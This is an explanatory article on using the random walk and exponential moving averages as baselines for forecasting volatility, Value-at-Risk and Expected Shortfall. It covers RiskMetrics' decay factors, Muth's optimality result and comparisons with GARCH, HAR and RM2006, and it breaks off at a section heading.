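# Exponential moving averages and the random walk as baselines for forecasting financial risk

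## Financial risk measures and the two simple forecasting rules

Forecasting financial risk means predicting how far the value of an asset or portfolio may move over a coming period, usually the next day. Unlike price forecasting, it doesn't require predicting the direction of the move. A bank's risk managers need to know how large a fall to prepare for, even if they don't know whether the bank's holdings will rise or fall tomorrow. Researchers have built many statistical models to forecast risk, and they usually judge a new one against a baseline, a much simpler forecast that the model should beat. Two especially common baselines are the random walk, which uses today's risk as the forecast for tomorrow, and the exponential moving average (EMA), which uses a weighted average of past risk, with the most weight on recent days.

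### Returns, volatility and the size of bad losses

Financial risk measures are calculated from returns. A return is the proportional change in price from one period to the next, so a share that goes from 100 to 98 has returned −2%. Researchers mostly use the log return, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new price to the old. For small moves it is almost the same number (−2.02% in this case), and it is convenient because the log returns of successive minutes add up to the log return of the day.

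Variance is the average squared distance of returns from their mean. Volatility is the square root of variance, which is the standard deviation of returns. Over a single day the mean return is tiny compared with the volatility, so analysts often ignore the mean and use the squared return as a rough measure of that day's variance.

Volatility counts gains and losses alike, but risk managers care mainly about losses. Two other measures, Value-at-Risk (VaR) and Expected Shortfall (ES), therefore focus on losses. *A high-frequency approach to Realized Risk Measures* (Gatta, Lillo and Mazzarisi, 2025) describes them as the most widely used risk measures in finance. VaR at the 5% level is the return that the portfolio has a 5% probability of falling below. ES is the average return when the return is at or below VaR.

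Suppose a portfolio is worth $1 million and its last 100 daily returns are a fair guide to tomorrow. The five worst were −4.0%, −3.1%, −2.6%, −2.3% and −2.0%. The fifth worst of 100 is the cutoff for the worst 5%, so the 5% VaR is −2.0%, a loss of $20,000. The ES is the average of the five, −2.8%, or a loss of $28,000. Practitioners often drop the minus sign and quote both as losses. If the worst return had been −9.0% instead of −4.0%, the VaR would still be −2.0%, but the ES would be −3.8%.

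One reason regulators and academics have come to prefer ES is that VaR does not reflect the size of losses beyond the threshold. Another reason is that VaR, unlike ES, can penalise diversification. For example, if two independent loans each have a 4% chance of default, the 5% VaR of either loan alone shows no loss. The chance that at least one of them defaults is 7.8%, so the 5% VaR of the pair does show a loss, even though spreading money over two borrowers is more prudent.

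If returns followed the normal distribution, there would be little need for three separate measures, because the 5% VaR would always lie 1.645 volatilities below the mean and the ES 2.06 volatilities below it. Suppose the portfolio above has a daily volatility of 1.2% and a mean of about zero. The normal formulas then give a VaR of −1.97%, close to the value from the 100 days, but an ES of only −2.48%, which is too mild. The normal formula usually understates the ES of real returns because their distribution has heavy tails, meaning that extreme days occur more often than a normal curve allows. A good volatility forecast is therefore a large part of a good forecast of VaR and ES, but these also depend on the shape of the tails.

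### Estimating what nobody observes

The risk of a given day can't be observed directly, even afterwards, so a risk forecast can't be checked the way a temperature forecast can be checked against a thermometer. Volatility, VaR and ES describe the whole range of returns that might have occurred that day, but only one return is observed. A day with a small return may still have been risky. Analysts therefore have to estimate the day's risk using a proxy, an observable stand-in for the true value.

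The squared daily return is the simplest proxy for variance, but it is imprecise, even though it is right on average. If returns are normal with a true volatility of 1%, then on about one day in five the return is within a quarter of a percent of zero, and the squared return is less than a sixteenth of the true variance. Across all days, the proxy's typical error is about 140% of the true variance.

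Prices recorded within the day help a great deal. Realised variance is the sum of the squared returns over short intervals of the day:

realised variance = r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²

where r₁ to rₙ are the returns of the n intervals. The New York Stock Exchange trades for 390 minutes a day, which makes 78 returns of five minutes each. With independent normal returns and a constant variance through the day, 78 intervals cut the typical error from about 140% to about 16%.

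Dividing the day into shorter intervals improves the estimate only up to a point, because very short returns also pick up the mechanics of trading, such as recorded prices bouncing between what buyers offer and what sellers ask. This bounce is not risk in any useful sense. Gatta and colleagues therefore compare several settings, from 39 returns a day to 130. They also leave out the hours when the exchange is closed, so their measures cover only the trading session. Realised variance is a far better proxy than the squared daily return, but it is still noisy.

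Daily VaR and ES are harder to calculate from intraday returns than realised variance is. Squared returns can be summed to give the realised variance for the day, but summing the 5% quantiles of three-minute returns does not give the 5% quantile of daily returns. Calculating VaR and ES therefore requires an assumption about how short returns combine into a daily one. Gatta and colleagues fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the returns within a single day, derive the distribution of their sum, and calculate VaR and ES from it. Unlike realised variance, the results depend on the chosen distribution.

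All the methods in the last few paragraphs are estimators. An estimator measures a day's risk using data from that day or earlier, while a forecaster is a rule that turns past risk estimates into a prediction for a later day. After the market closes on Tuesday, for example, an estimator can compute Tuesday's realised variance, and a forecaster can use that figure, perhaps with those from earlier days, to predict Wednesday's. The two are easy to confuse because many familiar methods combine them. An EMA of squared daily returns, for instance, is a crude estimator followed by a simple forecaster. The distinction matters because either can cause a poor forecast.

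### Volatility clustering

All of this is useful for prediction because risk does not jump about at random from day to day. Large price moves, up or down, usually follow other large moves, and small moves usually follow small ones. This well-known pattern in financial data is called volatility clustering. Benoît Mandelbrot described it in 1963, in a sentence that Chakraborti and colleagues repeat in their review *Econophysics* (2009).

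The usual measure of persistence is autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with its own earlier values. For returns, it is close to zero. *Econophysics* reports that the autocorrelation of one French bank share's returns dies out within a few minutes, so a trader can infer almost nothing from a recent rise about whether the share will rise again. Absolute returns, which keep the size of each return but drop its sign, are much more persistent. The autocorrelation of the share's five-minute absolute returns starts above 70% and is still above 10% after several hours of trading.

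The bank share's behaviour is common. In 2001 the mathematician Rama Cont listed eleven statistical properties found in many markets, which Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2023) quote in full in *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets*. The list includes the absence of autocorrelation in returns, except over very short intervals, and positive autocorrelation of volatility over several days. Cont also noted that the autocorrelation of absolute returns fades slowly, roughly as a power of the time elapsed, with an exponent between 0.2 and 0.4. At an exponent of 0.3, the correlation between periods 100 steps apart is still about a quarter of the correlation between neighbouring periods.

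So the likely size of tomorrow's return can be forecast to some extent, although its direction is close to unpredictable. Yesterday's risk helps predict today's, and the risk of several weeks ago also helps, but less.

### The two rules

The random-walk rule uses this persistence by taking the latest estimate of a risk measure as the forecast of its next value. If Tuesday's estimated volatility is 3%, the forecast for Wednesday is 3%, whatever Monday's estimate was.

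The random-walk rule forecasts that risk will stay at its latest estimated level. In finance, "random walk" most often refers instead to prices, where each price is the previous one plus an unpredictable change, so the best forecast of tomorrow's price is today's. That model doesn't specify how large the changes will be. After a volatile day in which a share closes at 100, someone can consistently forecast a price of 100 and a volatility of 3% for tomorrow. In the simplest textbook random walk of prices, volatility never changes, so the random-walk rule would be a bad way to forecast risk. It would be better to use the average of all past estimates, with no special weight on the latest. The rule is reasonable even if risk doesn't wander without limit, as long as risk moves slowly compared with the forecast horizon.

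The random-walk rule passes the full error in the latest estimate on to the forecast, and that error may be large. An EMA reduces the effect of that error by averaging all past values, with weights that shrink by a constant factor with each step back in time. The latest observation gets a weight of alpha in the forecast, and the previous forecast gets a weight of one minus alpha, called the decay factor, or lambda. When alpha is one, the EMA becomes the random-walk rule. A smaller alpha gives a steadier forecast that responds more slowly to a real change in risk. Risk managers usually write EWMA, for exponentially weighted moving average. Luxenberg and Boyd (2024), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Models*, describe its memory by a half-life, the number of periods after which a weight has fallen by half. At a decay factor of 0.94, the half-life is about 11 days.

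### From submarines to bank portfolios

The EMA originated outside finance. Gardner (2005), in *Exponential smoothing*, traces its use in forecasting to Robert G. Brown, an analyst for the US Navy in the Second World War. In 1944 Brown tracked submarines so that a mechanical computing device could work out where a destroyer should aim its depth charges. His tracking model was in essence an EMA in continuous time. In the early 1950s he adapted the method to data that arrive at intervals, such as the demand for spare parts in naval stores.

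The Navy adopted the EMA throughout its inventory systems because updating it requires only the previous forecast and the newest observation, whereas an ordinary moving average requires a stored history for every item. Brown presented the work at a conference in 1956 and published a book on it in 1959. Charles Holt, working independently with Navy support, developed related methods for data with trends and seasonal patterns, and forecasters still call the whole family exponential smoothing.

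The method spread to bank risk departments through RiskMetrics, a system for measuring market risk that J.P. Morgan developed and first documented publicly in 1994. The bank later spun the business off as a separate company, RiskMetrics Group. The company's *Return to RiskMetrics* reduces the system to two assumptions, that returns are normally distributed and that an EMA of past returns is the best way to estimate their volatility. The average is actually taken over squared returns, with a decay factor of 0.94 for daily data. VaR can then be calculated directly from the volatility and the normal distribution. RiskMetrics Group was describing its own product when it wrote that the model had become "the standard in the field", but the model did become a standard reference point for academics too.

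### The richer alternatives

Three other forecasters come up constantly as rivals to the simple rules.

GARCH(1,1) is the standard model for daily returns. It calculates the next day's variance as the sum of a constant, a multiple of the last squared return, and a multiple of the last variance. The analyst estimates the constant and the two multipliers from past data. When the multipliers add up to less than one, the forecast drifts back towards a long-run level.

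The heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) model regresses future realised variance on its past averages over the latest day, week and month. The longer averages let it mimic the slow fading of volatility clustering with very few coefficients. According to Gatta and colleagues, models of this kind, which work directly on realised measures, have broadly outperformed GARCH.

AR(1) is a regression of a series on its own previous value, with an intercept. It applies to any risk measure that has a series of estimates, including VaR and ES. With an intercept of zero and a slope of one, it is the random-walk rule.

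Unlike the two simple rules, each of these models includes a normal level to which risk tends to return after a crisis or a calm spell. Each also has coefficients estimated from the data, whereas the random-walk rule has nothing to estimate and the EMA has at most one number. Even so, these models often do not beat the simple rules easily. This raises the questions of why the simple rules are so hard to beat and how to use them when testing a new way of measuring risk. They could serve as rivals to the new method, or as fixed forecasters that turn its estimates, and those of its competitors, into predictions.

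## How the random walk and the exponential moving average compute a forecast

A single line of algebra describes each rule. Let xₜ stand for the risk figure on day t, such as a squared return or a VaR estimate, and fₜ₊₁ for the forecast of the next day's figure, made after the market closes on day t. The random-walk rule is then

fₜ₊₁ = xₜ

and the EMA is

fₜ₊₁ = α xₜ + (1 − α) fₜ

where α is the newest-value weight, between zero and one. Rearranging the EMA gives fₜ₊₁ = fₜ + α(xₜ − fₜ). In other words, the EMA keeps its previous forecast and corrects it by a fixed fraction of its latest error. The random-walk rule corrects the whole error every day.

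### A large return followed by calm

Suppose the variance forecast for today was 1.00 percent squared, a volatility of 1%, and the market then falls 3%. The squared return is 9. An EMA with a decay factor of 0.94 weights the squared return by 0.06 and the old forecast by 0.94, so its new forecast is 0.54 + 0.94 = 1.48, a volatility of 1.22%. The random-walk rule, applied to the same squared returns, forecasts 9, a volatility of 3%. If returns are normally distributed, the 5% VaR for tomorrow is −2.0% under the EMA and −4.9% under the random-walk rule.

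If tomorrow's return is 0.5%, the random-walk forecast falls from 9 to 0.25 and its VaR shrinks to −0.8%, while the EMA falls only from 1.48 to 1.41. After 20 days of 0.5% returns, the EMA is about 0.61, and roughly a quarter of that still comes from the single 3% day.

The EMA looks more sensible here only because calm followed the fall. If the fall had started a crisis in which squared returns averaged 9 from then on, the EMA would have taken about 11 days to rise halfway from 1 to 9.

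### Weights and memory

The previous forecast is itself an average of older figures. Substituting its formula into the recursion, then doing the same for the forecast before it, and so on, gives

fₜ₊₁ = α xₜ + α(1 − α) xₜ₋₁ + α(1 − α)² xₜ₋₂ + …

The weights add up to one. With λ (one minus alpha) at 0.94, the latest day has a weight of 6%, the day before it 5.64%, and the day before that 5.30%. The half-life of the weights is ln 0.5 / ln λ days. The latest N days together have 1 − λᴺ of the total weight, so 99% of the weight falls within the latest ln 0.01 / ln λ days, or about 74 days when λ is 0.94.

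| Newest-value weight (alpha) | Decay factor (lambda) | Half-life in days | Days carrying 99% of the weight | Variance forecast after the 3% return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random walk) | 0 | none | 1 | 9.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 2 | 8.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 6.6 | 44 | 1.80 |
| 0.06 | 0.94 | 11.2 | 74 | 1.48 |
| 0.03 | 0.97 | 22.8 | 151 | 1.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 69.0 | 458 | 1.08 |

The random-walk rule, with an alpha of one, is one extreme. At the other, as alpha approaches zero, the weights become almost equal over any history of realistic length, and the EMA approaches the plain long-run average. (At exactly zero the recursion never moves from its starting value, however much data arrives.)

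Another way to express an EMA's memory is by the length of the plain moving average it resembles. If the observations are independent and equally noisy, an EMA has the same random error as a plain average of the latest 2/α − 1 observations, and the average age of the data is also the same. Software often calls this number the span, which is about 32 days at a lambda of 0.94. If the true variance stayed constant, the typical error would be about 25% of the true variance for an EMA with that span, compared with about 140% for a single squared daily return.

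### The notation trap

The same symbol means different things in different papers. In RiskMetrics and most later work on risk, lambda is the weight on the previous forecast, but in *How do standard time series forecasting benchmarks translate to finance?* (2026), it is the weight on the newest value, equal to 2/(span + 1). Luxenberg and Boyd use beta for the decay factor, Gatta and colleagues use it for the span, and in GARCH it is usually the coefficient on the previous variance.

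Confusing the two weights can change the forecast greatly. Putting RiskMetrics' 0.94 on the newest value gives a variance forecast of 8.52 after the 3% return, instead of 1.48. A weight of 0.9 on the newest value places 99% of the total weight on the latest two days, which is nearly a random walk, while the same 0.9 on the old forecast spreads that 99% over 44 days. Gatta and colleagues use the nearly random-walk version to forecast VaR, so a reader who assumes the RiskMetrics convention would reproduce a quite different rule.

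Spans can also be misleading, because an EMA gives some weight to days older than its span. Gatta and colleagues also use an EMA with a span of 21, about a month of trading days, to estimate the average daily return. It gives the newest value a weight of 0.091, and about 14% of its total weight falls on days more than a month old. The most reliable way to check any formula is to find the number that multiplies the newest observation.

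### What the rules average

RiskMetrics averages squared daily returns and treats the mean return as zero. González-Rivera, Lee and Yoldas (2007) explain in *Optimality of the RiskMetrics VaR model* that it does this because expected returns are difficult to estimate precisely. *How do standard time series forecasting benchmarks translate to finance?* instead estimates the mean with another EMA and subtracts it from each return before squaring.

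Using realised variance as the input matters most for the random-walk rule, which does no averaging. Suppose the five-minute returns on the day of the 3% fall give a realised variance of 4, compared with a squared return of 9. The random-walk forecast is then 4 instead of 9, while the EMA forecast is 1.18 instead of 1.48. With squared returns, the random-walk rule would also forecast zero risk after any day when the price closed unchanged. A value of alpha that suits squared returns is likely to be too low for realised variance, because a less noisy observation should get more weight.

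Analysts can also apply either rule to a series of volatility or VaR estimates, but an average of volatilities differs from one based on variances. If two days have variances of 1 and 9, the average variance is 5, which is a volatility of 2.24%, while the average of the two volatilities, 1% and 3%, is 2%. Averaging variances never gives the lower figure, so an EMA of volatilities tends to be lower than the square root of an EMA of variances.

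An EMA can also be adapted to estimate VaR directly from returns. Luxenberg and Boyd start from the fact that the EMA minimises the weighted sum of squared distances from past observations. Replacing squared distance with pinball loss, whose expected value is smallest at the true quantile, gives a weighted quantile of past returns. This method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it has no exact recursion, so the analyst has to store the past returns. Luxenberg and Boyd propose an approximation that keeps a fixed window of recent data and summarises older data in a quadratic function. Another difficulty is that a lambda of 0.94 gives an effective sample of only about 32 days, and 5% of that is fewer than two returns.

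### Starting values

The recursion needs a starting forecast before any data have arrived. After n days, its weight is still λⁿ. After 75 days, that is about 1% if λ is 0.94 and 10% if λ is 0.97.

Forecasters usually reserve some early data to set the starting variance. *When Does Learning Improve Correlation Mixtures for Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall?* (2026) uses the first 75 squared returns of each estimation window for this, then runs the recursion over the rest. González-Rivera and colleagues reserve 500 days when they fit lambda to a whole series and 250 when they fit it to a shorter rolling window.

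Luxenberg and Boyd avoid needing a starting value by dividing the weighted sum by the total weight so far, which is 1 − λᵗ after t observations. The first estimate is then the first observation, and later estimates are weighted averages of the observations so far. The correction matters in short samples. With λ = 0.94, the weights on the first ten days add up to only 0.46, so a recursion that starts from zero would give less than half the correct variance.

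### Forecasts for more than one day

The random walk and the EMA each give the same forecast for every future day. The EMA's forecast for tomorrow is also its best guess of tomorrow's squared return, so updating the average with that guess leaves it unchanged. *Asset volatility forecasting* (Araneda, 2021) shows that the forecast variance for a period of T days is therefore T times the one-day forecast, and the volatility is √T times the one-day volatility. The EMA's one-day variance forecast of 1.48 becomes 14.8 over ten days, a volatility of 3.85%.

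Risk managers often scale VaR by the same square root, partly because regulators have usually asked for a ten-day figure. González-Rivera and colleagues point out that this scaling is exact only if the RiskMetrics model is correct and returns are normal. Taylor's *Volatility Forecasting with Smooth Transition Exponential Smoothing* (2004) cites warnings that the rule can substantially misestimate volatility over longer periods.

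The EMA has no normal level for risk to return to. Suppose a GARCH(1,1) model has the same variance forecast for tomorrow, 1.48, but a long-run variance of 1.00, and closes 2% of the gap each day. Over ten days, its total variance forecast is 14.4, close to the EMA's 14.8. Over 250 days, the GARCH total is 274, a volatility of 16.5%, while the EMA total is 370, a volatility of 19.2%. After a calm spell, the EMA would instead forecast too little risk for the year ahead. GARCH(1,1) reduces to the EMA when its constant is zero and its two multipliers add up to one.

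### How RiskMetrics chose 0.94 and 0.97

In the 1996 edition of the *RiskMetrics Technical Document*, J.P. Morgan and Reuters calibrated the decay factor on about 480 financial series. For each series, they found the value that minimised the root mean squared error of the variance forecast, using the squared return as the outcome. They then averaged these values, giving more weight to the series with smaller forecast errors. The result was 0.94 for forecasts of the next day and 0.97 for forecasts of the next month, both applied to daily returns.

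The best values for individual series in the published table range from 0.835 to 0.995, which means half-lives from less than four days to more than four months. So 0.94 is a compromise across markets.

The compromise is reasonable because a large bank may hold thousands of positions, and fitting a separate lambda to each would be laborious and risk overfitting. The EMA also extends to pairs of assets by averaging the products of their returns. Araneda points out that using the same lambda for every pair guarantees that no portfolio has a negative forecast variance, whereas using separate values would not.

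RiskMetrics Group left the volatility procedure unchanged when it restated the model in 2001, and *When Does Learning Improve Correlation Mixtures for Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall?* still uses a decay factor of 0.94 in 2026.

### Disputes over the decay factor

Researchers have challenged the RiskMetrics values on three grounds: the frequency of the data, the purpose of the forecast and its horizon.

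Bollen (2014), in *What should the value of lambda be…?*, tests a lambda of 0.97 on monthly S&P 500 returns from 1957 to 2013. An EMA of squared monthly returns is used to forecast each month's realised volatility, which is calculated from daily returns. Over the full sample, the best lambda is between 0.70 and 0.73 by ordinary error measures, and about 0.88 by measures that adjust for the level of volatility. Bollen concludes that 0.97 is far from optimal, with errors 5% to 20% larger than those of the best lambda, depending on the measure.

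That is true of monthly returns, but it is a weak objection to RiskMetrics, which applies 0.97 to daily returns. This value gives a half-life of 23 days on daily data and 23 months on monthly data. Bollen's own best values have half-lives of about two to five months, longer than the 23 days RiskMetrics uses for its monthly forecasts. This does not necessarily mean that RiskMetrics' half-life is too short, because a single squared return per month is a very noisy input and needs more averaging.

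Bollen also finds that the best lambda changes a lot over time and recommends estimating it from recent data. Refitting the EMA's lambda to the previous 36 months before each forecast gives values mostly between 0.4 and 1. Some of this variation may reflect real changes in the market. But 36 noisy observations can't determine a decay factor precisely, so the fitted value would vary even if the market hadn't changed.

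González-Rivera and colleagues object that RiskMetrics fits lambda to variance when the aim is often to forecast VaR. They refit lambda by pinball loss on nine daily series from 1995 to 2004, covering US share indices, exchange rates and Treasury bill yields. The two methods mostly agree for currencies but can differ sharply for shares. On the NASDAQ index, squared error gives a lambda of 0.98 (a half-life of 34 days) for ten-day forecasts, while pinball loss at the 1% level gives 0.83 (less than four days) if returns follow a heavy-tailed Student t distribution.

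The values of lambda fitted to VaR give better VaR forecasts only some of the time. González-Rivera and colleagues compare them with a fixed 0.94 over the last 1,000 days of each series. With normal returns, the fixed value has the lower loss on five of the nine series at both the one-day and ten-day horizons. At one day, its loss ranges from 6% lower to 7% higher than that of the fitted value. This is probably because only about 15 of the roughly 1,400 to 1,500 returns in each estimation window fall beyond the 1% quantile, so a few bad days can determine the fitted lambda.

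Araneda tests how the best fixed lambda changes with the forecast horizon, using 22 large US companies from 2000 to 2020 and scoring forecasts of all their variances and covariances together. The best lambda rises from 0.89 for one-day forecasts to 0.92 for five days, 0.95 for ten and 0.98 for 21. Longer forecasts benefit from longer memory because a brief burst of volatility is a poor guide to the month ahead. But the exact value makes little difference to accuracy. At 21 days, the mean squared error is 0.01486 with the best lambda and 0.01489 with RiskMetrics' 0.97. At one day, 0.94 is not significantly worse than 0.89.

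Araneda reports a large gain from changing lambda over time. The method uses the value that would have been best for the forecast period ending the day before, which lowers the mean squared error by 14% at five days, 27% at ten and 24% at 21. This result deserves caution because a 21-day period ending yesterday shares 20 of its days with the one ending today, so the chosen lambda appears to draw on most of the outcome it is supposed to forecast. Araneda finds no improvement at one day, where the periods don't overlap.

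Several of these studies find a different best lambda, but the loss changes so little around it that a fixed 0.94 or 0.97 is almost as accurate.

### Variants with changing weights

Other researchers have changed the form of the rule. Taylor's smooth-transition exponential smoothing lets alpha vary with the latest return:

αₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(β + γVₜ))

Here Vₜ is either the latest return's deviation from its mean or the absolute size of that deviation. The most successful version uses both, each with its own coefficient. The formula keeps alpha between zero and one, and if γ is zero the method is an ordinary EMA. Taylor chooses the coefficients that bring the forecasts closest to realised weekly volatility, which is calculated from five daily returns because the squared weekly return is a poor guide to that week's risk.

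In inventory control, adaptive versions of the EMA usually raise alpha after a surprise, because demand may have moved to a new level. Taylor finds that alpha should fall after a surprise when forecasting volatility. On weekly S&P 500 returns, the fitted alpha is about 0.11 after a week with no surprise, 0.08 after a 6% fall and 0.03 after a 6% rise. A very large return is partly a freak event, and squaring exaggerates it, so it should get less weight. Falls get more weight than rises of the same size because stock market volatility tends to increase more after bad news.

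Across eight national share indices, with 200 weekly forecasts for each, the ordinary EMA's root mean squared error averaged about 10% higher than this version's. The gain is worthwhile, but this version requires three coefficients instead of one. It also loses the simple formula for forecasts several periods ahead, because the future weights depend on returns that haven't happened yet.

RiskMetrics Group itself moved away from the single EMA with RM2006. Zumbach (2006) explains in *A gentle introduction to the RM 2006 methodology* that volatility clustering fades slowly, which a single decay factor can't reproduce. With a decay factor of 0.94, a return from six months ago has almost no weight, although volatility at that time still has some bearing on today's. RM2006 therefore combines several EMAs whose memories lengthen geometrically, from short to very long. The combined weights start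 high and fall quickly, then level off into a long tail. They also depend on the horizon, so a one-day forecast relies mainly on the last few days and a one-year forecast draws much more on the distant past. The parameters are the same for every asset, as in the original system.

Zumbach compares how often returns fall beyond each method's forecast thresholds with how often they should. By this measure, RM2006 is about three times as accurate as the older methods, and its six-month forecasts are as good as their ten-day ones. The comparison comes from the company that sold RM2006. The new weights also don't explain all of the improvement, because RM2006 replaces the normal distribution with a Student t distribution and adds a forecast of the mean return. The Student t's heavier tails would better predict how often extreme losses occur, even with the old EMA.

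## When the simple rules are the best possible forecast

J.P. Morgan found its decay factor of 0.94 by trying values on past data, and most of its critics found theirs the same way. For one kind of series, forecasters can derive the best value from theory instead.

The theory came from economics. In 1957 Milton Friedman used an EMA of past income to measure "permanent income", the part of income that people can expect to last. This was plausible, but he had not proved that an EMA was the right average. In 1960 John Muth worked backwards to find the kind of series for which an EMA would be the best forecast. *Herman Wold on Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighed Forecasts* (Lang, 1987) shows that the result was already implicit in a 1938 doctoral thesis, in two chapters that few economists seem to have known.

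### A moving level seen through noise

Muth's series has two parts:

xₜ = μₜ + εₜ

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + ηₜ

Here μ is a level that follows a random walk, and ε is noise that affects only one observation. The noise and the changes in the level are unpredictable and uncorrelated with each other. In a risk forecast, μ would be the true variance, x the day's estimate of it, and ε the estimation error.

The forecaster sees only x. When x exceeds the forecast, part of the surprise usually reflects a lasting rise in the level and the rest is noise. The best forecast therefore rises by only a fraction, alpha, of the surprise.

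Its value depends on a single ratio, q, which is the variance of the daily change in the level divided by the variance of the noise. Shephard (2013), in *Martingale unobserved component models*, derives it with the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity. The derivation is short if the noise variance is set to one, so that the level-change variance is simply q. Let p be the error variance of the current forecast of the level. The new observation has an error variance of one, so the most accurate combination of the two gives the observation a weight of

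α = p / (p + 1)

The error variance of this combination is also p / (p + 1), or α. The level then moves before the next observation, which adds q. Once the recursion has run for long enough, the error variance is the same every day, so p = α + q. Rearranging the formula for alpha gives p = α / (1 − α), and equating the two expressions for p gives

α² / (1 − α) = q

If the shocks are normally distributed, no forecast based on past values of x has a lower mean squared error than the EMA. With other distributions, the EMA is still the best linear forecast, meaning the best weighted sum of past values.

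It is also the best forecast at every horizon. Future changes in the level are unpredictable, so the best guess for next year is the same as the best guess for tomorrow. In *Exponential Smoothing, Long Memory and Volatility Prediction*, Proietti (2014) points out that the only other model with this property is the pure random walk, which is a special case of this one. In *Models of Adaptive Forecasting*, Mincer (1969) expresses the same condition in terms of shocks. An EMA is optimal only if a shock today changes the expected value of every future observation by the same amount. If the effect fades, the best forecasts move back towards a normal level, which Mincer calls a "return to normalcy".

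The formula can also be solved for q, which shows what a given alpha implies about the data. RiskMetrics' alpha of 0.06 implies a q of about 0.004, so a typical daily change in the level is 6% as large as the typical noise. An alpha of 0.9 implies a q of about 8, with level changes almost three times as large as the noise. The random-walk rule is the limiting case with no noise, and the plain average is the limiting case where the level never moves.

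An analyst can check whether a given alpha fits the data by measuring the correlation between one day's change in x and the next day's. In Muth's model, this correlation is −1/(2 + q), and changes two or more days apart are uncorrelated. The correlation between consecutive changes should be about −0.50 if the right alpha is 0.06, −0.10 if it is 0.9, and zero if the random-walk rule is right.

### Better measurement needs a larger alpha

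The ratio q depends on the estimator as well as the market. Suppose the true variance is close to 1 and the best alpha for squared daily returns is 0.06. If returns are normal, the noise variance is 2, and the true variance typically changes by about 9% a day. Realised variance from 78 five-minute returns has only 1/78 of that noise variance if the true variance is constant during the day. Switching to it raises q from 0.004 to 0.30 and the best alpha from 0.06 to 0.42, even though the market is the same.

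The table shows the typical error in the forecast of tomorrow's true variance, as a percentage of that variance.

| Daily estimate | Best alpha | Error with best alpha | Error with alpha of 0.06 | Error with random-walk rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared daily return | 0.06 | 36% | 36% | 142% |
| Realised variance, 78 returns | 0.42 | 14% | 26% | 18% |
| Perfect measurement | 1 | 9% | 26% | 9% |

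The random-walk rule forecasts very poorly with squared returns, but with realised variance it beats the RiskMetrics EMA. For an EMA with an alpha of 0.06, replacing realised variance with a perfect measure of variance would barely reduce the forecast error, because almost all of the remaining error comes from the EMA's slow response.

Real intraday data are noisier than this example assumes, so 0.42 is probably too high in practice, but 0.06 appears too low. Proietti applies 0.06 to the logarithm of realised variance for 21 share indices and finds that the estimates are very smooth and that HAR forecasts the next day better. The alpha of 0.9 that Gatta and colleagues use for VaR is reasonable only if their daily VaR estimates contain very little noise.

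Muth's model also assumes that the noise has constant variance, which is false for squared returns, since their noise grows with the true variance. But Shephard's more general version lets the variances of the noise and the level changes both change over time, and the best alpha still depends on their ratio. If the two variances grow in proportion, alpha settles at the same value as before. Just after the noise increases, though, the newest observation should temporarily get less weight. This is consistent with Taylor's finding that alpha should fall after a very large return.

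### GARCH without a normal level

With h for the variance forecast and r for the return, GARCH(1,1) is

hₜ₊₁ = c + b hₜ + a rₜ²

An EMA of squared returns is the same formula with c = 0 and a + b = 1. If returns followed this restricted model, the EMA would give the exact variance of the next return, and no other forecast could improve on it.

*Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (Donker van Heel and Shephard, 2025) starts with an EMA and adds a pull towards the long-run mean. The result is a recursion of the same form as GARCH(1,1), in which the new value is a weighted average of the previous value, the latest observation and the long-run mean.

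The RiskMetrics document from J.P. Morgan and Reuters includes a GARCH(1,1) model for sterling. Each variance forecast adds 0.881 times the previous variance and 0.0828 times the latest squared return to a constant of 0.0147. The two coefficients are weights that add up to 0.964. The remaining weight of 0.036 goes to the long-run variance, which is the constant divided by 0.036, or about 0.41.

In this model, half of any gap between the current variance and its long-run level closes in about 19 days. Suppose the variance forecast for tomorrow is 1.2, almost three times the long-run level. GARCH then forecasts a variance of 1.09 on day 5, 0.73 on day 25 and 0.50 on day 60, while the EMA forecasts 1.2 for all three days. Over the first 25 days as a whole, the EMA's volatility forecast is 13% higher than GARCH's.

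EMA and GARCH forecasts differ little one day ahead. If a day's forecast variance and its squared return are both 1.2, the EMA forecasts 1.20 for the next day and GARCH forecasts 1.17, a difference in volatility of just over 1%. The EMA doesn't pull its forecasts back toward a normal level, which is a serious fault when forecasting next quarter but matters little for tomorrow. Even at long horizons, GARCH's advantage depends on estimating the normal level accurately and on that level staying the same.

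### Shocks that fade slowly

GARCH(1,1) corrects the EMA by letting shocks fade, but only exponentially. In the sterling model, 97% of a shock's effect on the variance is gone after 100 days. Actual volatility tends to lose most of a shock quickly and the rest very slowly. Cont noted that the autocorrelations of absolute returns fade more slowly than any exponential, which econometricians call long memory.

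No single alpha can reproduce both parts, but HAR's daily, weekly and monthly averages can come close. Suppose its coefficients are 0.4 on the latest day, 0.3 on the average of the latest five days and 0.2 on the average of the latest 22. The latest day then gets a weight of 47%, each of the four days before it gets 6.9%, and each of the 17 days before those gets 0.9%. An EMA with the same weight on the latest day would give the fifteenth most recent day less than 0.01%. HAR's intercept can put the remaining 10% on a long-run level.

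RM2006, the later RiskMetrics method, achieves a similar effect by mixing EMAs. The version that Proietti describes uses 15 EMAs with time scales from 4 to 512 days, each about 1.4 times as long as the one before. It puts about 12% of the total weight on days more than six months old, compared with 0.04% for a single EMA with a decay factor of 0.94.

Yet Proietti finds that the two RiskMetrics methods perform almost identically on realised variance, probably because both give the latest observation a similarly small weight. That weight is about 0.08 in RM2006 and 0.06 in the original method, which is far too low for such a precise input. The long tail of weights in RM2006 doesn't correct its slow response to recent news.

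A simpler approach keeps the EMA and models the deviations from it. In *Volatility and Risk Estimation with Linear and Nonlinear Methods*, Dettling and Bühlmann (2002) use exponential smoothing to track the slow-moving level of log realised volatility for three exchange rates, then forecast each deviation from that level with an autoregression on earlier deviations. They fit the model on 1,000 days and test it on the next 1,600. It is among their most accurate methods, about as accurate as a formal long-memory model, and more complex nonlinear models bring no improvement.

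The similar results are consistent with Dettling and Bühlmann's point that it is very difficult, perhaps impossible, to tell from the data whether volatility has long memory or a level that shifts over time. Proietti also cites work showing that occasional breaks can look like long memory. Either explanation is a reason for a forecaster to keep some weight on the distant past, but long memory, unlike a permanent shift, implies that volatility will eventually return to normal.

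### The sign of the return

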